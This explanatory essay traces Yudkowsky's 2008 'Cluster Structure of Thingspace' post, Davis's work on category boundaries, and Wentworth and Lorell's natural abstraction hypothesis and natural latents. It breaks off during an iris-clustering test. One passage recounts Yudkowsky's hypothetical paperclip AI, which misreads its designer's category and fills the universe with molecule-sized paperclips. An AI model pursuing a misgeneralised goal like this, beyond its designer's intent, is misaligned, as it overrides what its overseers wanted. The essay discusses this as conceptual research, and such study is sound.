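# Yudkowsky's "The Cluster Structure of Thingspace" as a precursor of natural abstractions

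## The 2008 post: categories as clusters of similar things

*The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* is a short essay on what words such as "bird" and "mother" refer to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 8 February 2008, and it is now on LessWrong, the forum he later founded. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a space, which he calls thingspace, with one dimension for every property a thing can have, so that each object is a single point. Similar objects lie close together, and a word like "bird" refers to a cluster, a region much more densely filled with objects than its surroundings. From 2021 the researcher John Wentworth developed a related and stronger claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis, that many different minds will come to use the same concepts.

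The essay is the seventh post in *A Human's Guide to Words*, as listed by the LessWrong Wiki. The series is about how people misuse words and why they often cannot define a word any way they like. Throughout the essay, Yudkowsky argues against the view that a word names a class with necessary and sufficient conditions, meaning a set of properties that all members have and no non-member has in full. He calls such classes Aristotelian, while philosophers and psychologists call the view the classical theory of concepts. The philosophers Margolis and Laurence, who also use birds as their example, describe how classification works on this theory. A person breaks the concept BIRD into its constituents and checks each one against the object, which is a bird if and only if they all apply. Learning reverses this process, as the learner assembles the concept from simpler parts.

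Yudkowsky's counterexample to this view is Fred, who has nine fingers. Humans have ten fingers, so a strict Aristotelian should conclude that Fred is not human, but people conclude that he is a human with nine fingers. This is a weak refutation of Aristotle, because an Aristotelian can answer that the number of fingers was never part of the essence of a human being, and at least one reader called the example a straw man. An older story, which Yudkowsky tells in *Similarity Clusters*, makes the point better. Plato's Academy is said to have defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes the Cynic responded by producing a plucked chicken. The Platonists then added broad nails to the definition. Yudkowsky observes that if the original definition had really been their concept of a human, they would have accepted the chicken as one. They rejected it because they had met enough humans to see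 that the chicken was nothing like them.

### Points, clouds and clusters

Yudkowsky begins with colour. It is hard to judge by eye how much closer blue is to blue-green than to red, but the distances can be calculated if each colour has coordinates for its red, green and blue components. Blue is (0, 0, 5), blue-green is (0, 3, 2) and red is (5, 0, 0), so the straight-line distance from blue is about 4.2 units to blue-green and about 7.1 to red.

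A robin can be represented as a point in the same way. Its volume and mass each give one coordinate, and its DNA gives millions more, one for each base, with four possible values. Shape and colour are included too, though each needs more than one axis. With enough dimensions, the point's position holds all the information in the bird itself. Some of that information is repeated, since mass, volume and density each get an axis although any two of them determine the third. Representing robins as points also makes patterns easier to see. Plotted by mass and volume, they fall nearly on a straight line, which is hard to notice while thinking of them as "cute little wing-flapping creatures".

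Someone who doesn't know a robin's exact mass and volume can replace the point with a small cloud, thickest where they think the true values most likely are. If they know the bird's density better than its mass or volume, the cloud lies close to a slanted line, because mass equals density times volume. This cloud describes one person's beliefs about one bird, so it differs from a cluster, which consists of many actual birds near one another. The argument about words depends on clusters.

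To connect clusters with words, Yudkowsky borrows the terms "extension" and "intension" from philosophy. A word's extension is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the description or mental criterion people use to apply it. In *Extensions and Intensions*, an earlier post in the series, he identifies the intension of his "tiger" concept with a pattern of neurons that processes signals from the visual cortex and determines whether they come from a tiger. (Philosophers more often use "intension" for an abstract meaning than for something in the brain.) Nobody can fully describe such a pattern in words or point to every tiger, so a verbal definition or a set of examples conveys only part of the concept.

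The word "mother" illustrates the intension. In the central case, a woman conceives a child, gives birth to it and supports it. An egg donor who never sees the child is a "genetic mother", a woman who carries a foreign embryo to term is a "surrogate mother", and a woman who raises a child that is not genetically hers is an "adoptive mother". Cognitive psychologists call a category with a central case and variants around it a radial category. Yudkowsky pictures its intension as a glow in thingspace, brightest where genetics, birth and child-raising coincide and fainter over egg donors.

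Yudkowsky illustrates the extension by imagining every bird in the world placed in thingspace. Robins, sparrows, canaries and pigeons would form many tight clusters around a dense centre. Eagles and falcons would lie a little way off, and penguins, chickens and ostriches further out, like a cluster of galaxies with a few outliers. When he adds the glow to these points, robins and sparrows shine brightly, ostriches and penguins dimly, and Abraham Lincoln, who is far away, not at all.

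The brightness stands for typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge a thing to be. Yudkowsky introduced typicality in the preceding post, *Typicality and Asymmetrical Similarity*, with findings from cognitive psychology. When people press a button to mark sentences true or false, they respond faster to "A robin is a bird" than to "A penguin is a bird", and their reaction times agree well with their direct ratings of how well an example fits the category. The classical theory doesn't explain why a robin should be a better example of a bird than a penguin, since both pass its test for being a bird.

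### Which came first

Yudkowsky prefers the picture of glowing points because he thinks that "First came the structure-in-the-world", an idea that turned out to matter more than the picture. Birds already lay in clusters before anyone had a word for them, and people observed the distribution and formed a category whose glow roughly covers it. This claim goes well beyond saying that categories are fuzzy. Someone could agree that robins are more typical than penguins and still think that human interests or the habits of a language drew the category. Yudkowsky states the order of events as his own view and offers little argument for it. His terms also blur the order slightly, because *Extensions and Intensions* defines the extension of his "tiger" concept as everything he calls a tiger, and that set depends on his brain as much as the intension does. For the claim to work, the distribution of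 animals has to come first, rather than the extension.

If "bird" refers to a cluster, the definition "feathered flying things" serves to direct the listener to that cluster, and the listener can learn the rest by observation. Elsewhere in the series, Yudkowsky calls definitions treasure maps. Penguins don't fit this definition because they don't fly, but he accepts the exception, since no short description could match the full structure of thingspace. When a definition picks out the intended cluster well enough in practice, he thinks it fair to call an objection to it "nitpicking".

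He adds that a natural cluster may have no necessary and sufficient properties. Birds are a doubtful example. A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's later LessWrong post *Concepts Don't Work That Way* (2011) pointed out that "feathered, winged, bipedal, endothermic (warm-blooded), egg-laying, vertebrate animals" seems to cover every bird, including penguins, and nothing else. Yudkowsky had already allowed for something like this in *Similarity Clusters*, where he grants that the right gene sequences could single out all and only humans, but would still fall far short of everything humans have in common. So a strict definition can exist even if it isn't what people have in mind when they recognise a bird. The commenter argued that such definitions are still useful because they settle borderline cases.

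The post does not contain several things that later readers associate with it. Yudkowsky does not mention AI or claim that different kinds of minds would find the same clusters. He gives no algorithm for finding clusters, no threshold for when a group of points counts as one, and no method for choosing which of the endless possible properties to use as dimensions.

Yudkowsky sets the distances between birds to match, as closely as possible, how similar the birds look to humans. This raises a more awkward difficulty, because the discovery that robins lie near sparrows might then be a fact about human eyes and not about birds. A reader commenting on *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* asked whether a penguin is more like an eagle or a salmon. Penguins cluster with eagles as "birds" if the measure is the last common ancestor, and with salmon as "sealife" if it is habitat. The example suggests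 that there is no single correct set of clusters until someone has chosen a measure. It doesn't show that people invent clusters, since penguins do share ancestors with eagles and water with salmon. In the bird example, Yudkowsky leaves the choice of measure to human perception.

Perceived similarity is not a proper distance. A distance is the same in both directions, but Yudkowsky reports in *Typicality and Asymmetrical Similarity* that people rate Mexico as more similar to the United States than the United States is to Mexico. He regards this as a bias, like supposing that Kansas is closer to Alaska than Alaska is to Kansas. A map of the birds would have to correct the bias or average it out, so it would not show quite how people see them.

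### Forerunners

Most of the ideas in the post predate it. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein denied that all games share a feature that makes them games. He found instead "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing" (quoted in *Games and Family Resemblances*, 2009), which he compared to the resemblances within a family. But things related by family resemblance need not form a cluster. They can form a chain in which each thing resembles the next, with no dense centre and nothing in common between the two ends.

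In *Family Resemblances* (1975), the psychologists Rosch and Mervis tested Wittgenstein's idea. They had 400 students list the attributes of 120 everyday things, twenty from each of six categories such as furniture, fruit and weapons. In four of the categories only one attribute held for all twenty members, and in the other two none did. But the more attributes an item shared with the rest of its category, the more typical people had rated it, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. In a space built from separate similarity ratings, the most typical items lay at the centre, much as robins do in Yudkowsky's picture. Rosch and Mervis thought it reasonable that categories come to reflect "the correlational structure of the environment", which is close to Yudkowsky's claim about what came first.

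Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, gave a reason why clusters exist, which the post does not. In his account, a natural kind (a grouping that belongs to the world itself) is a set of properties that tend to occur together because some causal process keeps them together. No single property has to be present in every member. Biological species are the standard example.

Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish cognitive scientist, had already worked out the geometry. In his theory of conceptual spaces, a natural concept is a convex region, meaning that anything lying between two members is also a member. Green forms a convex region in a space of hue, saturation and brightness. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's artificial property "grue" applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. Once time is added as a dimension, grue is not convex, because its region splits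 at that date. Gärdenfors builds such spaces from psychological data, including judgements of similarity. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, object that the result describes an economical mind rather than the world's own divisions. They point out that the theory provides no way to distinguish natural kinds from fictional ones. The objection also applies to Yudkowsky's map of the birds, as long as human judgement sets the distances.

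### The charge of unoriginality

Some readers have called the post a reinvention of this earlier work. One commenter wrote that its ideas were "not new; not even a little" and wished that Yudkowsky had used them to introduce readers to the existing work on classification, from fuzzy mathematics to decision trees. Harsher critics complain that coining terms like "thingspace" cuts LessWrong off from the philosophers who had been studying vague concepts for decades. Another commenter replied that the word is useful and that someone who knows neural networks would understand it immediately.

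Reason (2021), in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, tried to settle the question by offering bounties for clear precedents in mainstream philosophy. The attempt failed, partly because the literature is so large and partly because Yudkowsky names many of his sources himself, including the American pragmatists Charles Peirce and William James. The post just before this one, on typicality, cites Rosch and the linguist George Lakoff, so the complaint is wrong about the psychology, at least for anyone who reads the series in order. It is more justified about the philosophy, since neither this post nor any of the three before it mentions Wittgenstein, Boyd or Gärdenfors.

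Reason also found that recent analytic philosophy mostly supports the series' view of meaning and reached it first, but that philosophers were slow to act on it. Many still treat the search for necessary and sufficient conditions as their default method, so the post's target is less of a straw man than the example of Fred suggests. Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher who read LessWrong as a graduate student and whom Reason interviewed, remembered it as somewhere between "high-level amateur" and "low-level professional" philosophy, and did not think its theses were far from the mainstream. Boyd's clusters are in the world and Gärdenfors's regions are in the mind. If Yudkowsky added anything, it was probably drawing the category and the birds in the same space, which makes it possible to ask how well the category fits the birds.

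## 2008 to 2021: measuring clusters and choosing dimensions

On 23 February 2008, fifteen days after the thingspace post, *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* restated its idea in terms of probability. Yudkowsky describes the clusters that deserve names as "concentrations of unusually high probability density in Thingspace". By this he means regions where properties occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Someone who sees a few properties of a thing in such a region can predict others.

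Information theory can measure how much one property predicts another. It starts from entropy, which is a person's uncertainty about a variable, in bits. If a variable X takes its values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is H(X) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. When there are two, four or eight equally likely values, this is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the right one. Yudkowsky's example has a variable X with eight equally likely states, which has 3 bits of entropy, and a variable Y with four, which has 2. If they were unrelated, it would take five questions to find both. But suppose that X and Y are always both odd or both even. Someone who learns that X is 5 then knows that Y is 1 or 3, and needs only one more question. The pair has 4 bits of entropy, one fewer than the two variables have separately, and this difference is their mutual information:

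I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one variable by observing the other, and it is the same whichever one you observe.

Yudkowsky's standard example of clusters is a factory conveyor belt that carries two kinds of object. "Bleggs" are typically blue, egg-shaped and furred, and contain vanadium. "Rubes" are typically red, cube-shaped and smooth, and contain palladium. Suppose that 45% of the objects are blue eggs, 45% are red cubes, 5% are blue cubes and 5% are red eggs. Half the objects are blue and half are eggs, so colour and shape each have 1 bit of entropy. Together they have 1.469 bits, so they share 2 − 1.469 = 0.531 bits of information. If colour and shape were unrelated, each of the four combinations would make up 25% of the belt. Blue eggs and red cubes are the two clusters because they are much more common than that.

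Yudkowsky concludes that a short word for a combination of properties is worth having if the combination is more common than it would be by chance, or if it helps to predict something else. If someone coins the word "wiggin" for people with green eyes and black hair, but the two traits are unrelated and predict nothing further, Yudkowsky calls the word a lie, or at least an error. One commenter objected that some messages, such as those about tigers, are rare but urgent, so the best language would not simply minimise average message length.

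### A label that makes the features independent

High mutual information doesn't guarantee separate clusters. Robins plotted by mass and volume lie close to a straight line, so each measurement predicts the other well, but the birds don't have to form groups along the line. Bleggs and rubes are different because a single label, "blegg" or "rube", can account for the whole connection between their features.

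Yudkowsky introduced this label as part of a neural network. In *Neural Categories* (10 February 2008), he compares two networks that predict an object's unseen features from its observed ones. The first connects each of five features directly to every other, which takes ten connections. Activation passes back and forth until the network settles, which can take a long time, and the same evidence may count twice. For example, activation for "glows in the dark" increases activation for "contains vanadium", which then increases activation for "glows in the dark" again. The second network connects each feature only to a central node that represents the category, so it needs five connections and gives its answer in one step.

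The second network captures less detail in return. If red objects never glowed, but red furred objects were like bleggs in every other way, the first network could store the exception in a direct link between colour and glow. The second has no such link, so it cannot represent the exception. Yudkowsky guessed that the brain is closer to the second network, because that design is fast, uses few resources and is good at telling cats from dogs. A later commenter thought a sparse version of the first was more likely.

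In *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, published on 1 March, Yudkowsky (2008) explains what the central node means in terms of probability. He considers five properties of humans, including speaking a language, wearing clothes and having red blood. Each is evidence for the others, and learning one doesn't remove the connections among the rest. But a sixth variable, "human", may remove them. Once we know that his character Nude Nellie is human, her lack of clothes is no reason to doubt that she can speak. The properties are then conditionally independent given the category, which means that once we know the category, none of them is evidence about any other. Statisticians call a model that assumes this "naive Bayes". Yudkowsky says that the assumption "usually isn't quite true" but makes calculations much easier, and that the second network is mathematically equivalent to naive Bayes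 if its units are of the right kind.

In the example of the blue eggs and red cubes, suppose each object has a hidden label, blegg or rube, with equal probability. Its colour and shape each match the label with probability 0.947, independently of each other. Both match with probability 0.897 and both fail to match with probability 0.003, so colour and shape agree in 90% of objects, as they do on the belt. These probabilities therefore reproduce all the figures above, including the 0.531 bits. Given the label, colour and shape share no information, so neither helps predict the other within a cluster. They predict each other across the whole belt because each is evidence about which cluster an object is in.

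With only two features, other labels work just as well. Colour itself would do, because all blue objects have the same colour, which leaves nothing for shape to predict. A third feature rules out colour as the label. If the metal inside each object also matches the hidden label with probability 0.947, 90% of blue objects are eggs and 90% contain vanadium. Both features would occur in 81% of blue objects if they were independent given colour, but they actually occur together in 85%. Colour no longer accounts for the connection between shape and metal, but the hidden label still does. A category is therefore more informative about the world when it accounts for the connections among many features.

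Such a label may not exist. A commenter on *Neural Categories* gave the example of cars, whose colours, dents and makes are related closely enough that a battered hot-pink Mercedes is surprising, although no category explains the relationship. Under the March post, a reader called Psy-Kosh asked for a simple mathematical test of when a central variable exists, and nobody in the thread supplied one. Another reader, JulianMorrison, suggested looking for things that share information and inventing a name that makes them independent, which is close to what Wentworth proposed thirteen years later.

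### Which dimensions?

Yudkowsky's bird map depended on a measure of distance, and a reader of *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* asked what that measure was. Yudkowsky replied that thingspace may not need one, since naive Bayes sorts objects without using distance. For algorithms that do need distances, he said statisticians often rescale every axis to have a standard deviation of 1, which he admitted was ad hoc. A reader of the post's 2012 rerun instead gave every axis the same range, and thought there were other, equally arbitrary choices. Under the original post, a commenter replied to Yudkowsky that rescaling the axes still doesn't settle how to measure distance, and asked whether (2, 2, 2) or (4, 1, 1) is closer to (1, 1, 1). The first is closer in a straight line, at 1.7 units against 3, but both are 3 units away if one adds up the differences along each axis.

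Even if Yudkowsky is right that thingspace doesn't need a distance measure, the choice of properties remains open. Stretching the colour scale doesn't change how much information colour and shape share, but choosing different properties can. The mass and volume of robins share a great deal of information, while their density and volume share very little, because robins differ little in density. Both pairs describe the birds equally well, since each can be calculated from the other. Adding redundant dimensions also creates shared information, and thingspace has many of them. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), Yudkowsky concedes that this redundancy may leave thingspace "too poorly defined" to have a size.

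Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer, later examined how the choice of dimensions affects categories. Davis (2019), in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, points out that dolphins cluster with water-dwelling animals on some dimensions and with mammals on others. He compares them to the point (1.1, 2.1, 9.1, 10.2), which is close to (1, 2, 2, 1) on its first two coordinates and to (8, 9, 9, 10) on its last two. Across all four coordinates, it is about 11.6 from the first point and 9.8 from the second, so it is close to neither. The two classifications of dolphins therefore don't contradict each other, and using every dimension at once would not show which is right.

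Davis returned to the subject on 8 January 2021 with a much longer post, *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*. He argued against the idea that people may redraw a category's boundary as freely as governments redraw a border. A category, he says, is part of a model that makes predictions, and some boundaries lead to worse predictions than others. Suppose a number is equally likely to be any integer from 1 to 8. Learning whether it is odd or even gives one bit of information, as does learning whether it is above or below 4.5. But for guessing the number's size, the first fact reduces the average squared error only from 5.25 to 5, while the second reduces it to 1.25. Both facts have the same mutual information with the exact answer, so something else has to determine which bits are useful.

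Davis applies the same test to a more detailed version of the blegg factory, with eight grades each of blueness and egg shape and a yes-or-no reading for vanadium. Before anyone sorts the objects, the average squared error is about 13.63. Knowing the natural category reduces it to 1.38, but a category with a deliberately crooked boundary reduces it only to 4.12. If nobody cares about blueness and the calculation omits it, the natural categories still give a lower error, 0.69 against 1.81. Davis concludes that values can legitimately determine which dimensions matter and how much, but that the data then determine the best boundary. An engineer who part-owns the factory's supplier, which earns more for bleggs than for rubes, might want to count some rubes as bleggs. Davis regards that as deception because the engineer benefits from other people's worse predictions.

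The distinction is hard to maintain. A commenter imagined a "neural fireplace" that gives everyone in a house a realistic hallucination of a fire. Davis accepted that it belongs with real fireplaces if only the experience matters, but not if the reason for including it is that a friend who runs the company would be sad to see it left out. The commenter replied that "things the friend wants us to treat alike" is also a feature people might care about. Davis answered that such a category is "thin", because membership predicts nothing else. The job title "Vice President" is similarly thin if the pay and duties are those of a menial job. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes that the world contains "thick" sets of dimensions, in which many properties are correlated, and Davis had not explained why it does.

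### The exchange between Davis and Wentworth

In the comments on Davis's 2021 post, Wentworth wrote that "clusters in thingspace" is a metaphor for conditional independence. He said that thingspace has no standard set of axes, and that finding the right features is most of the problem. In his view, the concept of a tree contains the information about particular trees that is relevant to other trees. Someone who had all of that information would learn nothing more about one tree by examining another. He added that such concepts are roughly discrete, so a slightly different concept would either fail to make the trees independent in this way or include more unneeded information. This would explain how people can mean the same thing by "tree" after seeing only a few examples.

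Davis replied that his own approach looked for clusters on dimensions that someone had already chosen. He took Wentworth to mean that this gets the problem backwards, because the world has no ready-made features, but its patterns of conditional independence allow a mind to construct features on which clusters appear. Davis wondered whether the choice of distance might then be as unimportant as the base of the logarithm in the formula for entropy, which only changes the unit. Wentworth thought this was basically right. He gave the example of finding clusters shaped like bell curves by grouping points so that those in each group are independent given its mean and variance. He wrote that Bayesian clustering "isn't just an analogy, it's an example of the problem", though it usually adds assumptions about the form of the clusters.

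Davis still didn't see where features come from. He listed ten pairs of numbers, which he had generated from two bell curves, and asked the reader to imagine them as an AI's sensor data. He could see how the AI might recognise the pattern and form a concept for it. But the data had reached the AI already arranged in pairs, and he asked how it could learn to arrange data that way itself. He also asked whether it was enough to find any transformation of camera pixels that revealed conditional independence. "Roughly speaking, yes", Wentworth answered. He said that features are typically the summaries that make parts of the pixel data independent of one another, and that a further search finds summaries that make those features independent, and so on at higher levels.

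Yudkowsky's posts describe naive Bayes, a way to decide which category an object belongs to, which treats the object's features as independent given its category. Wentworth's condition is instead about what the category contains, and it requires separate objects to be independent given the facts about their category. A newcomer to the factory learns about bleggs in general from each one, and so gets better at predicting the next. But once the newcomer knows how blue bleggs are on average and how much they vary, seeing the colour of one more doesn't help predict another's.

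His answer closes part of the gap by giving a plausible account of where dimensions come from. It also explains why thick sets of them exist, since many properties will agree if one summary lies behind them all. But a complete record of the world would also make things independent, so Wentworth asks for the smallest summary that does. Concepts are discrete if there is only one such summary, or at least no others close to it. He claims this in the exchange without arguing for it. The two-feature example above shows that when there is little data, conditional independence alone can allow several labels.

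The search also has to start from some set of raw data. A commenter asked whether one set of concepts could be best for both a bat, which relies on hearing, and a bird that sees ultraviolet light. Another suspected that people are born with rules about which features to look for, and mentioned the image generator pi-GAN, whose designers built in the assumption that pictures come from three-dimensional scenes. HLRS's *Does clustering identify natural kinds?* summarises a similar dispute among philosophers. David Watson claimed that some clustering algorithms can identify some natural kinds, and Tom Sterkenburg objected that no general guarantee is possible. Wentworth offered no guarantee either, and his draft explaining why the metaphor works was still incomplete at the time.

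Even if the search succeeded, someone would still have to choose which dimensions to use for a given purpose. The search might well find both the summary that dolphins share with other mammals and the one they share with fish. Davis's point that the choice depends on what one wants to predict therefore still holds.

### Categories drawn by values

Yudkowsky had described a more serious limit in *Unnatural Categories*, posted on 24 August 2008, six months after the thingspace post. His first example is poison. Hemlock and cyanide have little in common that would separate them from carrots and water, and we find out which are poisonous by seeing what they do to a human body. This need not be a problem for the cluster picture because, as Davis later put it, a category can be compact in a space of effects on human health and still look crooked in a space of chemicals.

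Yudkowsky imagines one poison that destroys a kidney and another that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. People call only the second fatal. He argues that people distinguish the two because they care far more about the brain, and that prediction alone doesn't require the distinction. He calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it, and his examples include "person" and "true happiness". Most people would hesitate to count permanent electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centre as true happiness, however much it resembles other happiness, because they don't think it is good.

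This is a stronger dependence on values than Davis allows. If values only select the dimensions, the data can still determine the boundary. But people can agree on every measurement of a patient with severe brain damage and disagree about whether the patient is still a person. Searching for conditional independence in the patient's body would not settle the question. Including the people making the judgement in the search might work better, since their values are also part of the world, but it would then be a study of them as well as the patient.

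Yudkowsky's last example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its designer trains it on examples of paperclips and near misses, such as staples, until it sorts new objects as the designer would. Later it considers molecule-sized paperclips, which the designer never thought of and would have rejected, and fills the universe with them. For most people "paperclip" is a fairly natural category, with a simple test of whether the object holds papers together. Someone who values paperclips for their own sake has no such test, because the boundary is part of what they value. Yudkowsky hints that the AI could not solve this just by asking the designer and checking whether the answer is yes, because "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'" are also categories whose boundaries it would have to draw correctly.

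## 2021 to 2025: Wentworth's hypothesis and the mathematics of shared clusters

Three months after the exchange with Davis, Wentworth published *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), which announced a project to test the idea behind his comments. He uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of part of the world that leaves out most of the detail. For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only its angle of rotation.

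Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three parts in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. The first is that many different kinds of minds will converge on roughly the same abstractions. The second is that these are mostly the ones humans use, and the third is that they mostly consist of information that is relevant far away from its source.

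Wentworth goes well beyond the 2008 post by claiming that an alien would probably sort animals into the same categories we do. This doesn't follow from Yudkowsky's claim that the clusters came before the words. Wentworth's reason is physical. Things directly affect only what is near them, so information has to pass through many intermediate steps to reach anything distant, and noise destroys most of it on the way. His "telephone theorem" states that only information conserved almost perfectly at every step can stay relevant over a long distance. Any mind that observes or influences things from afar has only that information to work with.

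Wentworth's other argument is about how babies learn words. A baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^8000000 possible images, and a learner who considered every possible rule for sorting them would need about that many labelled examples. The baby must therefore have a short list of candidate concepts before hearing the word. This is good evidence that humans share such a list, but weaker evidence that other minds would share it, because humans also have a common brain design. Wentworth said in the interview that his mathematics did not yet address which kinds of agents would converge. He also accepted that good performance alone doesn't require natural abstractions, since a system could scramble its inputs, work on the scrambled version and unscramble the answer. He expected convergence to come from pressure on minds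 to be robust.

It is unclear how much the hypothesis owes to the 2008 post. Wentworth knew the post's picture of clusters by January 2021, when he discussed it with Davis. But the text of his project announcement doesn't mention thingspace, and neither do his slides in Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, although they treat language as a clustering problem. In the AXRP interview, he traces his research to puzzles about bacteria and financial markets, which people describe as if they had goals. Two posts from 2024 do mention "clusters in thingspace", and in them Wentworth uses his mathematics to explain the picture. It is reasonable to guess that the picture also inspired the mathematics, but these sources don't establish it.

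### Natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell gave the hypothesis a more exact form with the idea of a natural latent. "Latent" is the statistical term for a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. A natural latent carries all and only the information that the parts of a system share. In *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024), they define it by two conditions:

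- Mediation: the parts are independent once the latent is known.
- Redundancy: the latent can be worked out from any one part.

One of their examples is a gas in a sealed, insulated box. The parts are the exact states of all the molecules at widely separated times. Collisions between molecules magnify any small uncertainty until an observer who measured an early state can predict almost nothing about a later one except its total energy, which never changes. So the states are independent given the energy, which satisfies mediation. The observer can also calculate the energy from the state at any one time, which satisfies redundancy.

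Each condition rules out something the other would allow. A complete record of the gas at every moment makes the states independent, but nobody could reconstruct it from a single moment. The number 7 can be worked out from any moment, but knowing it doesn't explain any connection between the moments. A variable that meets both conditions is the smallest summary that makes the parts independent, which is what Wentworth had wanted. It is the smallest because any other variable that satisfies mediation must contain at least as much information.

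Some systems have no natural latent. Suppose someone flips a coin three times without knowing its bias. The flips are independent given the bias, but a single flip is too little to reveal it, and no other variable works either. If there are 1,000 flips, split into two batches of 500, the bias is approximately a natural latent, because either batch gives a good estimate of it.

Wentworth and Lorell treat dogs the same way. A single dog may have three legs, so one animal isn't enough to establish the general properties of dogs. They therefore use large random groups of dogs as the parts. Alternatively, they weaken the redundancy condition, requiring only that the latent can be recovered from the remaining parts when any one is left out. Both versions hold only approximately, which they say is enough for the latent to capture approximately the information the parts share.

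The general properties of dogs include many that most people don't know, such as a typical dog genome, which takes up about 1.2 gigabytes. A person can organise their thoughts around this latent without knowing most of its value. Wentworth and Lorell regard it as an open question why doing so is useful.

### Thingspace revisited

The "Clusters In Thingspace" section of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* begins with a dialogue. A "Less Wrong Novice" explains that a few odd dogs at the edge of the cluster don't make the word "dogs" imprecise. The Novice defines the word exactly, by the statistics that describe the cluster, which requires no sharp boundary between dogs and everything else. A "Researcher" replies that different axes would produce different clusters, and asks which axes to use.

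Wentworth and Lorell find two natural latents in this picture. One is whether a particular animal is a dog, a latent over that animal's properties. Its face, fur, bark or genome alone is enough to identify it as a dog, and many of these properties become roughly independent once that is known. This latent is the central node of Yudkowsky's second network, with redundancy added. The other is the general properties of dogs, a latent over the dogs themselves, as Wentworth had proposed to Davis.

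They also use redundancy to address the choice of axes. If many different sets of properties reveal that something is a dog, then clustering animals by genome should pick out the same group as clustering them by appearance and behaviour. They propose looking for clusters that appear on most wide selections of axes, so that the exact selection matters little.

There is an apparent circularity in defining dogs by the general properties of dogs, since one has to know which animals are dogs to work out the properties. Wentworth and Lorell reply that ordinary clustering algorithms have the same circularity and work anyway. A standard algorithm starts with a guess about the clusters and repeats two steps:

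1. Assign each point to a cluster, using the current estimate of what each cluster is like.
2. Estimate what each cluster is like, using the points currently assigned to it.

The procedure stops when the answers no longer change. Different starting guesses can lead to different results, but Wentworth and Lorell say that in practice there are few distinct results and most clusters match from run to run.

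A commenter was not persuaded, so Wentworth restated the point with equations. Wentworth used general functions, but a numerical example illustrates the argument. If y = 2x and x = y/2, the second equation only repeats the first, so x could be anything. If y = 2x and x = y − 3, each variable is still defined by the other, but the only solution is x = 3 and y = 6. The algorithm's two steps are like the second pair because they are different equations. This answers the charge of circularity if someone has already chosen the data and the axes.

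The commenter's stronger objection was that people know to look at fur, bark and genomes because they already understand dogs, and they could have measured almost endless other properties. Agreement among the axes people already consider relevant is interesting, but it doesn't explain how they came to consider those axes. Wentworth agreed that the choice of axes was a separate problem and said he expected robustness to solve it. But a "wide" or "typical" selection of axes is itself a selection from some larger set, which he didn't specify in his answer.

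### Which parts?

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner had raised a more general form of this problem in a March 2023 review of Wentworth's work. All of Wentworth's definitions require someone to divide the world into variables first, and a different division can change the answer. The reviewers imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. Either particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But if physicists describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the redundancy may disappear. Physicists commonly use both descriptions, and neither is obviously the right one.

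Wentworth replied that there is a preferred division into variables because physical causes act locally. A variable that mixes the states of five distant places is a poor starting point, whereas redescribing each place separately does not change the information it shares with other places. The reviewers remained doubtful because a centre of mass, which combines the positions of many particles, seems a perfectly reasonable variable. Wentworth's answer is plausible for gases and gears but less helpful for dogs, because two minds that agree about space and time still have to get from there to features such as fur and barking.

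Another objection in the review was that the telephone theorem describes the limit of infinite distance. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so most everyday concepts would fail a strict test of long-distance relevance. Wentworth agreed. Natural latents partly meet this objection, because their two conditions can hold approximately between parts that are only moderately far apart.

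Even with an agreed division into parts, redundancy can be hard to satisfy. Under the 2024 post, another commenter pointed out that one cannot tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant, because the information is in how the atoms are arranged. Wentworth conceded that this was an open problem. Requiring that the dog be identifiable from each atom alone is too strict, but requiring only that it remain recognisable after losing any one atom is too lenient, since it would still be recognisable after losing far more. He wanted a condition in between, such as being able to recognise the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms. The obvious version fails because a message can be spread over many variables so that any 2% of them reveal it but no single one contains any of it. He thought a limit on how much information each variable can hold might exclude such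 cases.

### A test on flowers

In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell tried the cluster picture on real data. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* is about how two people with separate models of the world can mean the same thing by a word. They start by assuming that "words point to clusters in thingspace", and ask when two agents, Alice and Bob, will find equivalent clusters. Their mathematics guarantees this under three conditions. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about new data. The features must be independent within each cluster in each agent's model. And each agent must be able to identify an object's cluster with confidence while ignoring any one feature.

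Lorell used a standard dataset that gives the sepal length, sepal width, petal length and petal width of about 150 irises. He ran a common clustering algorithm on it twice from different starting points, and the two runs represented Alice and Bob. The algorithm describes each cluster with a separate bell curve for each measurement.

In each run, a flower's cluster label carried about 1.57 bits of information, which is close to the 1.585 bits of three equally common labels. To calculate how far the runs could disagree, Wentworth and Lorell first measured how much information about the label is lost by ignoring each measurement in turn. These losses added up to 0.168 bits for Alice and 0.246 for Bob, and in both cases ignoring petal width cost the most. Even with all four measurements, 0.099 bits of uncertainty remained about each agent's label. The bound for each agent is the sum of that agent's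 losses plus the remaining uncertainty about both labels:

| | Bound on uncertainty | Measured uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
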